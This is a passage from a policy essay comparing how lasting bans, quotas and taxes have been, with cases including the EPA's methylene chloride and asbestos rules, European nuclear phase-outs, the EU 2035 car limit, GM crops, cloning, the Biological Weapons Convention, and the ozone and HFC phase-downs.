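The EPA tried something much larger in 2024. Of 53 uses of methylene chloride, its new rule prohibited 40 and allowed 13 under strict controls, including an average exposure limit of 2 parts per million over eight hours. The existing workplace limit was 25. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the whole rule in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. It rejected a petition from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted stricter regulation. Jones, in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (2026), describes three main faults that the court found:

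- **One finding for the whole chemical.** The EPA had decided that methylene chloride as a whole presented an unreasonable risk. The court held that the act requires a decision about each use.
- **An assumption about workers.** The agency had assumed that they wear no protective equipment, which makes their exposure look higher. The court found that the record did not support this, and that it conflicted with past practice and workplace standards.
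- **Controls that went too far.** The act allows regulation only "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk, and the EPA had not shown that each use needed such tight restrictions.

The first of these faults looks partly avoidable. In 2020, under President Trump, the agency assessed the 53 uses separately and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them, according to Bergeson, in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (2026). That is more uses than the 2024 rule banned. The third fault would have been harder to avoid, because a finding that a use is dangerous does not show that a ban is the only way to remove the danger.

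The government had also stopped defending part of its case. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that in May 2025, with Trump back in office, the EPA told the court it was reconsidering two positions. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Section 6 Risk Management Rule (RMR) Litigation* (2025) identifies these as the single finding and the assumption about protective equipment. The court later rejected both. It might have done so anyway, since it had refused to pause the case and gave further reasons for its decision. But an agency's ban depends on the agency's lawyers to defend it, and a new administration can tell them to stop.

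The ruling will probably affect other chemicals. In *The East Fork Decision* (2026), the lawyers Bergeson, Engler and Schmit expect far-reaching consequences and conclude that the EPA will need a strong justification for dismissing any information in the record.

### The November 2026 ruling on asbestos

Two months later a different panel of the same court left a ban on asbestos standing. The EPA had issued the ban in March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt. It covers chrysotile, or white asbestos, in a few products: the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine, several kinds of gasket, brake blocks for oilfield machinery, and replacement vehicle brakes. These were the last remaining uses of chrysotile, because lawsuits had long since helped drive asbestos out of most other products.

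Chemical trade associations thought the rule went too far and asked the court to cancel the parts affecting chlorine and chemical production. The United Steelworkers union wanted interim protection for more workers. Public health groups and firefighters' unions wanted the ban to cover more types and uses of asbestos.

The court dismissed every petition without ruling on any of this, because no challenger had proved standing, the right to bring a case. A challenger needs an actual or imminent injury that the rule caused and that the court could remedy, and an association must show that at least one of its members could have sued. The judges raised the issue themselves a few days before oral argument; the EPA had not. *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026) notes that, on standing, the trade associations' opening brief contained little more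 than a citation and a remark that the rule directly affected them or their members.

*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) explains how each group failed to establish standing. The associations had not shown which companies belonged to them when they filed in 2024. "We don't fill in the blanks for petitioners," the court wrote. The Steelworkers described thousands of exposed workers without naming one, and raised standing only in a footnote. The firefighters did file evidence on time, including figures showing that firefighters get mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at twice the general rate. The court still thought the injury was too speculative.

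The ban is thus still law, but no court has approved the reasoning behind it. The court mentions *East Fork* in a footnote and declines to discuss what it means for other cases. In May 2026 the trade associations had also dropped what might have been a strong argument, that the EPA had overestimated the risk by relying on worst-case assumptions (American Chemistry Council, *Industry Petitioners' Notice of Withdrawal of Issue*, 2026). The court in *East Fork* later faulted the agency for much the same kind of assumption.

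The 2024 rule may have survived partly because industry had less to fight for than in 1989. The product was nearly gone, so few firms still had a reason to pay for a long lawsuit. The EPA announced in June 2025 that it would reassess the rule, but abandoned the plan a month later. Olin, a chemical company that the rule directly regulated and that could probably have proved standing, withdrew from the case in May 2026. The 1989 rule threatened a large industry and failed, so the survival of the 2024 rule is weak evidence of how a ban would fare against an industry at full strength.

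### The ban that Congress wrote itself

Congress banned polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) in the 1976 act itself instead of leaving the decision to the EPA. These toxic oils were used mainly as insulating fluid in electrical equipment. The act ended their manufacture and allowed continued use only in a "totally enclosed" manner, unless the EPA approved an exception.

The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of that for asbestos, where the EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable before it could stop anyone. Using PCBs outside enclosed equipment is illegal unless the agency finds that the use does not present an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also have no rulemaking record to challenge, because Congress does not have to support a statute with substantial evidence. To remove the ban, they would have to persuade Congress to repeal it or a court to strike it down as unconstitutional.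 Congress rewrote much of the same section of the act in 2016 and left the PCB ban in place.

But PCBs were an easier target than asbestos. Monsanto was almost the only US producer, and it stopped making them in 1977, before the ban on manufacture took effect, so no large industry was left to campaign for repeal. Perhaps Congress writes bans into law only when it expects little resistance. If so, statutory bans would last longer than agency bans even if the legal form made no difference.

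Congress can't legislate on every chemical either. Nakayama cites an estimate from around 1990 that 1,000 to 3,000 new substances appeared in workplaces each year. An agency can at least work through a list and correct a mistake without waiting for Congress.

### The ban or the burden of proof

The cases suggest that the burden of proof is the larger weakness. The 2024 rule in *East Fork* combined 40 prohibitions with 13 permitted uses, which were more like licences because a company could lawfully continue if it met the exposure limits. The court cancelled the whole rule. Had the EPA relied on exposure limits alone, it would still have needed to justify its single finding of risk and its assumption about protective equipment. The Second Circuit, by contrast, upheld the consumer ban, which had adequate evidence behind it. In the November case, the challengers bore a burden of proof and failed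 to meet it, and the ban remained in force.

Severity still matters because an agency has to prove more to justify a stricter rule. Under the old act, a complete ban was the hardest measure to justify because the EPA had to rule out every milder one. The current law no longer requires the least burdensome measure, but the EPA must consider substitutes before a ban, and the Fifth Circuit still requires evidence that each use needs the restriction imposed on it. Opponents of a ban on 40 uses can therefore challenge the evidence for each of the 40. They also have more reason to sue over a ban than over a milder rule, though milder rules attract lawsuits too.

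Four rulings are a small sample, and three of them come from the Fifth Circuit. Another court might have accepted the 2024 solvent rule. The Third Circuit, which is hearing the challenge to a similar rule on the solvent trichloroethylene, may soon show whether that is true. In a brief filed in August and published by the California Attorney General (2026), a group of states argues that the EPA was right to target the risk of that chemical as a whole. The court in *East Fork* rejected the same approach a month later.

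Lawsuits can also weaken rules that no court has struck down. By the Environmental Law Institute's count, companies, unions and environmental groups had filed 37 petitions against five of the EPA's new chemical rules by June 2025. In several cases the agency asked for a pause while it reconsidered. It delayed workplace requirements for some uses of trichloroethylene. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026) reported that the agency planned to propose a revised rule on perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, in the summer of 2026 and finish it in 2027. It was also considering later compliance dates for the existing rule. But the same administration defended an earlier rule that makes polluters liable for cleaning up two "forever chemicals", and won in August 2026, as Borst reports in *DC Circuit upholds EPA ‘forever chemicals’ Superfund rule*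 (2026).

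## Bans on technologies in energy and biotechnology

Parliaments or voters imposed most of the bans on whole technologies, so these bans are less vulnerable to lawsuits than the EPA's chemical bans. They are more likely to fall because voters or legislators change their minds, often when energy has become expensive or foreign companies are prospering with the banned technology.

### Five nuclear phase-outs

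Germany's first phase-out law, in 2002, worked partly like a tradable quota. It banned new reactors but let each existing reactor generate a fixed amount of additional electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer unused amounts between plants. The power companies had agreed to this with a government of Social Democrats and Greens. In 2010 a new government under Angela Merkel extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

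In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Merkel took the oldest German reactors offline within days. That summer parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022. During the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, parliament let the last three run a few months longer. They closed on April 15, 2023.

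Four other European countries decided to give up nuclear power, and all four have since reversed course or are trying to.

| Country | The decision | What followed | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 2002 law, tightened in 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 | No reactors, and a ban on new ones |
| Sweden | In 1980 parliament set 2010 as the end date | Two reactors closed under the policy; parliament voted in 2010 to allow replacements and later lifted the limit on their number | Six reactors running, with state aid on offer for new ones |
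| Italy | After a 1987 referendum, the last plants closed by 1990 | 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011 | No reactors, but a government that wants to allow them |
| Belgium | 2003 law | Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 | Two reactors due to run until 2035; new ones legal |
| Switzerland | Voters banned new reactors in 2017 | Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban | Ban in force until voters decide; existing reactors still running |

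The Swiss ban on new nuclear plants is the only one whose future is still undecided. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that parliament backed a government proposal to allow new plants. An alliance of left-wing and centrist parties then submitted more than 131,800 signatures for a referendum to stop it, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Its campaign committee argues that new plants would cost billions and hold back renewable energy. The vote is on February 28, 2027. The right-wing People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and business representatives want the ban lifted, while the Greens, the Social Democrats, the Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre Party want to keep it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

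### Why Germany's closures were hard to undo

A parliament can easily repeal a ban on new reactors, partly because repeal has few immediate effects. Sweden voted in 2010 to allow replacement reactors, and none had been finished 16 years later. Repeal lets a government signal that it takes energy security seriously without having to fund a reactor right away.

A closed reactor can reopen only if its owner wants it back, and the owners of Germany's reactors don't. In 2017 they paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and in return the state took over the storage of their waste. In 2021 they settled their compensation claims over the 2011 law for about €2.4 billion. They have since lost specialist staff and begun dismantling the plants, and in October 2025 the power company RWE blew up both cooling towers at its Gundremmingen site. This fits Patashnik's account of lasting reforms well, since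 the firms with the strongest reason to fight the ban accepted compensation and left nuclear power.

Public opinion explains the survival of Germany's nuclear ban less well. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, 59% of Germans thought closing the last reactors was wrong. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has also criticized the closure, but he governs with the Social Democrats, who helped write the 2002 law, and no operator is asking to restart its reactors.

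A nuclear plant's closure is easier to reverse while its equipment is intact. The owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, which shut in 2022, obtained a federal loan of up to $1.5 billion to restart it. Belgium kept open two reactors that were due to close, although their owner, Engie, had said that nuclear power was no longer part of its strategy. Both governments wanted the electricity enough to share the cost.

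Taxes on nuclear power fared worse than the German ban. Merkel's government paired the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes with a tax on reactor fuel. The Constitutional Court struck the tax down in 2017, and the state had to refund more than €6 billion. A few months earlier, the same court had upheld most of the 2011 phase-out but ordered some compensation. In Sweden, a tax on reactor capacity together with low electricity prices led owners to close four reactors between 2015 and 2020, twice as many as the official phase-out had closed. The owners warned that more closures would follow, and parliament abolished the tax from 2018.

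### The EU's 2035 limit on combustion cars

In 2023 the EU agreed that the new cars each manufacturer sells from 2035 must emit no carbon dioxide on average. A manufacturer that misses its target owes €95 per gram per kilometre of excess for each car it sells. Each petrol car emitting 120 grams per kilometre would therefore add about €11,400 to the bill. The charge rises smoothly with emissions, like one of Cooter's prices, but the limit is a legal duty, and the charge is high enough that politicians and carmakers usually call the rule a ban.

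Long before the deadline, carmakers, Germany and Italy pressed the European Commission, which drafts EU law, to relax the combustion engine phaseout (Amelang, 2026, *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout*). In December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90% cut in emissions from 2021 levels instead of 100%. Manufacturers would have to offset the remaining 10% with low-carbon steel made in the EU or with cleaner fuels.

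France and six other countries had enough votes to block anything weaker. But France also wanted strict "Buy European" rules for public subsidies and tenders, which Germany opposed. In October 2026, France agreed to accept a weaker car emissions target in exchange for German support for those rules. Under their plan, according to Reuters' *France, Germany near deal on car emissions, Britain 'Made in EU' status* (2026), the target would be 90% with no offsetting, which is broadly what German carmakers wanted.

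In November the European Parliament's environment committee went a little further. It voted 48 to 30 for an 87.5% cut, with extra credit for low-carbon steel and for small electric cars made in the EU, as The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) reports. The EPP Group, the centre-right bloc that led the effort, called the vote a major victory for the car industry.

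On December 5 Ireland, which was chairing the governments' negotiations, circulated a compromise close to the Franco-German plan. Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the compromise sets a 90% target and allows up to 4% of vehicles to run only on sustainable fuels. Ireland wanted ambassadors to agree on it on December 9, and the full Parliament was due to vote on its own position the same month. The 100% limit was therefore still law in early December 2026, but neither of the drafts that would replace it keeps it.

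Carmakers already had a substitute in the electric car. But the rule is harder to defend because Chinese companies, which are among the strongest makers of electric cars, have little political influence in Europe. German manufacturers said they needed more time because of Chinese competition and US tariffs. The credits for European-made electric cars look like an attempt to give domestic firms a larger share of the gains, and so perhaps a reason to defend what is left of the rule.

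Transport & Environment, a campaign group that opposes the changes, estimated that under the Commission's version about 85% of new cars in 2035 would still be battery-electric, and that car emissions between 2025 and 2050 would be about 10% higher than under the existing law. The later drafts are looser than the Commission's version. Even so, a rule that is no longer a ban can still push most of the market in the same direction.

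### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU has never had a law against genetically modified (GM) crops, but it required approval for each one, and from October 1998 to May 2004 it approved none, in effect banning new ones. Approval needed the support of a large majority of governments, and in 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block new applications until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

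The EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops was not a statute that seed companies could get repealed, so the challenge came from abroad. The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers were growing the crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU introduced its labelling rules and ended the halt by approving imported sweetcorn before the WTO ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

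The only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially is still an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt began. Since 2015, EU law has let each country forbid cultivation of GM crops on its own territory, and more than half have done so for all or part of it. Farmers could accept these restrictions because ordinary seed worked nearly as well and they could still use GM animal feed, which the EU imports in large quantities from the Americas.

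The rule began to weaken when the technology changed. Older GM crops usually carry genes from another species, which a laboratory can detect. Gene editing can make a small change that could also have arisen by natural mutation, so an inspector may be unable to tell an edited plant from a conventional one. In 2018 the EU's top court nevertheless held that edited crops fell under the strict GM law.

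The European Parliament adopted a separate law on gene-edited crops on June 17, 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the law's two categories. Plants equivalent to conventional ones follow a simplified procedure, while the others stay under the GM rules with some adaptations. Farm animals and microorganisms still have no simplified procedure. The law applies two years after it enters into force, from about mid-2028.

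At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot use the easier route, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Those two traits made GM crops a large business in the Americas, so the new law still restricts the crops that the rules originally targeted. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that thirty European farm and food organizations welcomed the law. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

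### Cloning and heritable genome editing

Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. In November 2001 a British judge ruled that the country's existing embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, and parliament passed a ban within three weeks. No scientist has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person since.

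It is hard to know how much the bans have done to prevent human reproductive cloning. The US House of Representatives voted to ban it in 2001 and again in 2003, but the bills also covered cloning embryos for research, and the Senate never passed them. The United States therefore has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person there either. The Dolly team needed 277 attempts to get one lamb, and few parents or doctors would accept those odds. People who want children can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm instead.

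Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, is easier to do, and someone has already done it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this but carried no criminal penalty, so a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then added a specific offence to its criminal code. The breach came to light because He publicized it. Without a confession or the parents' DNA for comparison, a small edit would be difficult to prove.

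A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on heritable human genome editing in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The American ban has an unusually fragile legal basis. It depends on a clause in the annual spending law that bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications involving such editing. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has kept doing since first passing it in 2015.

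Governments have relaxed these bans where patients could benefit. In 2015 Britain made an exception to its ban so that women with certain inherited diseases could have a child using part of another woman's egg. Investors have also started to fund research on editing embryos to prevent disease, and in 2025 a US company called Preventive announced about $30 million for it. Most couples at risk can already avoid passing on a single-gene disease by screening embryos, so the company will have to offer something that screening cannot.

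### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Nearly every country has joined and none has withdrawn, which makes it among the most successful bans when judged by legal survival.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors and broke it from the start. Around the time it signed, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian drug company. The whole Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the program's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's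 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the program in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Governments spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The countries that did comply had something of a substitute for biological weapons. The United States, for example, already had nuclear weapons when President Nixon gave up biological ones in 1969.

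### Whether bans last where nobody profits

The cases differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| Ban | Existing industry | Substitute | Visibility of a breach | What weakened it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running reactors in Germany | Four power companies | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Obvious | A short delay in the 2022 gas crisis |
| New reactors elsewhere | Few active builders | The same | Obvious years ahead | Gas prices, climate targets |
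| Combustion cars | Very large | Electric cars | Obvious at registration | Chinese competition, German and Italian pressure |
| GM crops in the EU | Mostly abroad | Ordinary seed | Clear for added genes, poor for small edits | Gene editing, trade disputes |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Almost none | IVF, embryo screening | Poor for small edits | Exceptions for patients |
| Biological weapons | State programs only | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very poor | Secret violation |

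One explanation for the pattern is that bans last where no profitable industry yet exists. Cloning fits this explanation, as does the contrast between cars and embryos. Callander's argument about regulating before an industry gains power implies the same.

Germany is the clearest case against this explanation. Its reactors were paid for and highly profitable, and their owners had won a 12-year extension months before parliament voted to close them. The explanation also doesn't account for governments that challenged or broke bans when no industry was profiting from the technology. Italy had no working nuclear industry to lobby for reactors after 1990, yet two of its governments have tried to bring them back. Nobody was making money from biological weapons in 1975, but the Soviet Union built them anyway, because a state can want a technology for reasons other than profit.

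### Whether moral objection keeps bans alive

Another explanation is that bans last where people across the political spectrum find the activity wrong. This explanation also fits cloning, and it may be why no government openly defends biological weapons, even one that has built them.

But bans can last without much moral feeling. The American ban on PCBs, which were used as insulating fluid, has survived for half a century, though few people have strong moral views about them. Germany's nuclear phase-out did have a moral movement behind it, but the closures went ahead even after most of the public had come to oppose them.

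Bans based on moral objection can also be overturned. In 2004 Italy, with strong support from the Catholic Church, banned the use of donated eggs and sperm in fertility treatment. A referendum to relax the law failed the next year because only about a quarter of voters turned out. Thousands of couples went to clinics in Spain and elsewhere, some sued at home, and in 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down the ban. Many people objected to the treatment, but those who wanted it had a much larger personal stake.

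The two explanations are also hard to separate, because moral disapproval keeps investors away. A company that expects scandal and prosecution doesn't build a cloning clinic, so no industry forms to lobby against the ban. Heritable editing may soon make the explanations easier to separate, because investors have begun to fund it even though the disapproval remains.

Irreversible commitments and the availability of substitutes seem to help explain why some bans lasted. The owners of Germany's nuclear plants accepted compensation and demolished them. European farmers had alternatives to genetically modified seed, and prospective parents can use embryo screening instead of embryo editing. Bans on building new reactors, by contrast, required no irreversible commitment, and they lost public support once gas became expensive.

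### The American slowdown without a ban

Some people who want to halt AI development cite US nuclear power as proof that regulation can stop a technology. The usual account is that Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, the commission's rules grew stricter every year, and the country built no new plants until 2023.

The number of working US reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered earlier. But utilities ordered no new reactors for roughly three decades from 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

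Regulation was part of the reason. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required changes to half-built plants. High interest rates made the delays very expensive. A hypothetical plant with $2 billion borrowed at 12% would owe $240 million in interest for each year of delay, on top of any construction costs.

Orders for new nuclear plants in the United States had collapsed by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but it grew far more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, which left utilities with plants they didn't need.

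More recent experience also suggests that regulation is not the whole explanation. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed 14 large reactors at eight sites. Utilities have finished two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024 at a total cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, spent about $9 billion before abandoning them. Although utilities had permission to build the rest, they chose not to start construction on most of them, largely because natural gas had become cheap. Strict rules may still be partly to blame, since they probably raised the cost of the designs that the commission approved.

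The slowdown was also largely limited to the United States. China has built more than 50 reactors since the early 1990s, and South Korea and France kept building after American orders stopped. The case is relevant to AI because it shows that high costs, some of them regulatory, can hold back a technology in one country for decades, but competition from a cheaper fuel caused much of the slowdown.

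Several US states banned new reactors, usually until the federal government found somewhere to put the waste. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, Kentucky in 2017 and West Virginia in 2022. None of the three has built a reactor since.

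## Quotas, taxes and tradable allowances

The bans on new reactors and combustion engines came under pressure once obeying them looked expensive. Quotas and taxes should face less of that pressure, because a firm that badly needs to continue the regulated activity can pay to do so. The controls on ozone-destroying chemicals have lasted nearly forty years, though Australia's carbon price lasted only two.

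### How a phase-down works

A phase-down needs a baseline, usually past production or use, and a schedule of falling percentages. Each year the regulator issues allowances totaling that year's percentage of the baseline, and a company uses up one allowance for every unit it makes or imports.

The United States is phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases in many air conditioners and supermarket freezers. *AIM Act EPA TT HFC Regulations*, a guide from the refrigeration manufacturer Hussmann, lists the limits as percentages of the 2011–2013 level: 90% through 2023, 60% through 2028, 30% through 2033, 20% through 2035 and 15% from 2036. The EPA (2025) put the 2026 limit on consumption at about 181.5 million tonnes, with each gas weighted by its effect on the climate. That limit will halve to about 91 million tonnes in 2029.

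The regulator also has to decide who gets the allowances. According to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025*, the EPA gives most HFC allowances to companies already in the business, based on each one's three highest years between 2011 and 2019. The allowances are not the companies' property, which makes it easier for the government to cancel them without compensation.

Most phase-downs also make exceptions for uses without a good substitute. For example, EPA's *HFC Allowances* lists a separate reserve for asthma inhalers. These exceptions can be large. Rich countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide, in 2005, but the other treaty members let American strawberry growers and other users keep using more than a third of the country's baseline amount that year.

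Trading lowers the cost of reaching a given total. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each use 100 tonnes of a gas, and the government requires them to halve their combined use to 100 tonnes. Replacing the gas would cost Alder $200 a tonne and Birch $1,000.

| How the government does it | Alder | Birch | Cost to both firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each firm must cut 50 tonnes | Pays $10,000 | Pays $50,000 | $60,000 |
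| Each gets 50 free allowances and may trade at $600 | Cuts 100 tonnes for $20,000, sells 50 allowances for $30,000, gains $10,000 | Buys 50 allowances for $30,000 | $20,000 |
| The government taxes each tonne at $600 | Cuts 100 tonnes for $20,000 | Cuts nothing, pays $60,000 in tax | $80,000 |

The firms use 100 tonnes in every row. Trading saves them $40,000 compared with the rigid rule in the top row, because Alder makes all the cuts. The tax produces the same cuts at the same $20,000 cost, but the firms also pay the government $60,000. Alder therefore has a reason to defend free tradable allowances, and both firms would prefer the rigid rule to the tax.

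Trading is less suitable where it matters who pollutes, since Birch's neighbours get no relief in the example. That is not a problem for gases that mix throughout the atmosphere.

### From the aerosol ban to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, exempting uses such as medical inhalers. The ban held, partly because propellants such as butane cost less than CFCs. But by the mid-1980s growing demand for coolants, foams and cleaning solvents had offset most of the fall in world production.

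The EPA suggested in 1980 that it might cap all US CFC production and let companies trade permits. Producers and users founded the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the plan, and the agency dropped it after Ronald Reagan became president.

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members later agreed to a complete halt, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones. They can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without sending the change back to every parliament, whereas the EPA never had a comparable power over the sulfur dioxide cap.

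The ozone controls mixed bans with several kinds of channeling.

| Part | What it did | Forbids or channels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | Ended most use of CFCs in spray cans | Forbids |
| Falling production limits | Left each country to divide its total among firms; the US used tradable allowances | Channels until the total reaches zero, then forbids |
| Trade limits | Barred members from trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty | Forbids the trade, but a country could escape by joining or by showing that it complied |
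| Multilateral Fund, from 1990 | Paid poorer countries' extra costs of switching | Channels, as a conditional subsidy |
| US excise tax, from 1990 | Charged more for chemicals that do more damage | Channels |

Without the trade limits, a company could have moved its CFC factory to a country outside the treaty and sold the output back to members. As more countries joined, the market left for outsiders shrank. China and India still held out, because they were just starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. They joined after the members created the fund, which has since spent more than $4 billion.

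American producers received their allowances free, based on their 1986 production. The quota made CFCs scarcer and more expensive, and the EPA expected producers to make billions of dollars in extra profit. The excise tax let the government take part of that profit. It started at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs, more than many buyers had been paying for the chemical itself, and reached $5.35 in 1995.

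High prices attracted smugglers. According to *Not Cool*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, ozone-depleting chemicals became the second most valuable contraband entering the United States in the 1990s, after illegal drugs. Cheating continued after the phase-out. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

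### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the largest CFC maker, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed harm, but it spent the next decade disputing that evidence and opposing controls. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

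Between those two dates, a panel of scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. One of DuPont's scientists had worked on the report. The timing therefore favors the company's explanation that it had followed the evidence.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasized DuPont's profit motive in a 1997 article, *There's Money in the Air*. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with many producers. DuPont was well placed to supply replacements, which would be harder to make and sell for more, but nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. The company had therefore shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when controls seemed unlikely. Edward Parson is more sceptical in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the negotiations, because DuPont had no substitute ready to sell when it changed its position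 in 1986 and could not be sure of developing one before its rivals.

American producers also worried that they might face strict rules at home while their competitors in Europe and Japan faced none, because NRDC had sued the EPA to force it to regulate CFCs. A treaty would at least bind those competitors too.

The legal threat best explains why DuPont accepted a treaty in 1986, and the science best explains the timing of its exit from CFCs in 1988. DuPont had less to lose from both decisions because it had the prospect of selling substitutes and because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. A company that made only CFCs would probably have kept fighting regulation.

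### The US quota on hydrofluorocarbons

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't harm ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase down HFCs as well. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020 with support from both parties, and President Trump signed it. The law borrows from the treaty's trade limits. From 2033, American companies may not export HFCs to countries without similar rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown*.

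The AIM Act contains the falling quota described above and also allows the EPA to restrict HFCs in particular products. In 2023 the agency used that power to set limits for more than 40 product categories. These limits are prohibitions, because a supermarket cannot buy the right to install a new system above the limit.

Courts have left the quota in place. Some refrigerant companies argued that Congress had given the EPA too much freedom in handing out allowances. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously rejected this argument in August 2025, according to the law firm Sidley. The Supreme Court declined to take up the question in June 2026 (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). The appeals court had earlier cancelled a ban on disposable cylinders, in which smugglers can hide HFCs, and a system for tracking cylinders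 electronically, both of which the EPA had added on its own (D.C. Circuit, 2023).

### The May 2026 rollback and who sued

In May 2026 the EPA weakened the product limits, which are set in global warming potential, the warming a gas causes compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) raises the limit for new supermarket systems from 150 or 300, depending on the design, to 1,400 until 2032. New cold-storage warehouses may go up to 700 until then, and some semiconductor equipment has until 2030 to comply. The agency said it wanted to keep the cost of living "as low as legally possible" and estimated savings of $976 million by 2050. It put no dollar figure on the cost to equipment manufacturers or the harm from extra emissions.

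The EPA could not change the quota, because Congress wrote the percentages into the law. A supermarket that installs an HFC system will therefore compete with other buyers for a shrinking supply. The agency acknowledged that this might raise prices. It projects an increase of 12 to 24% by 2029, according to ACCA, the trade association for air-conditioning contractors.

Five groups filed challenges in the D.C. Circuit within a month of one another, according to the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*.

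| Filed in 2026 | Challengers | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 24 | Three associations of distributors and contractors | Weaker limits for food stores and cold storage |
| June 25 | Two associations, including the main one for equipment makers | Weaker limits for food stores, and the 60-day start |
| July 20 | NRDC | The delay |
| July 21 | 18 states, the District of Columbia and New York City | The rollback |
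| July 24 | ALTA Refrigeration and a trade association | The section on cold storage |

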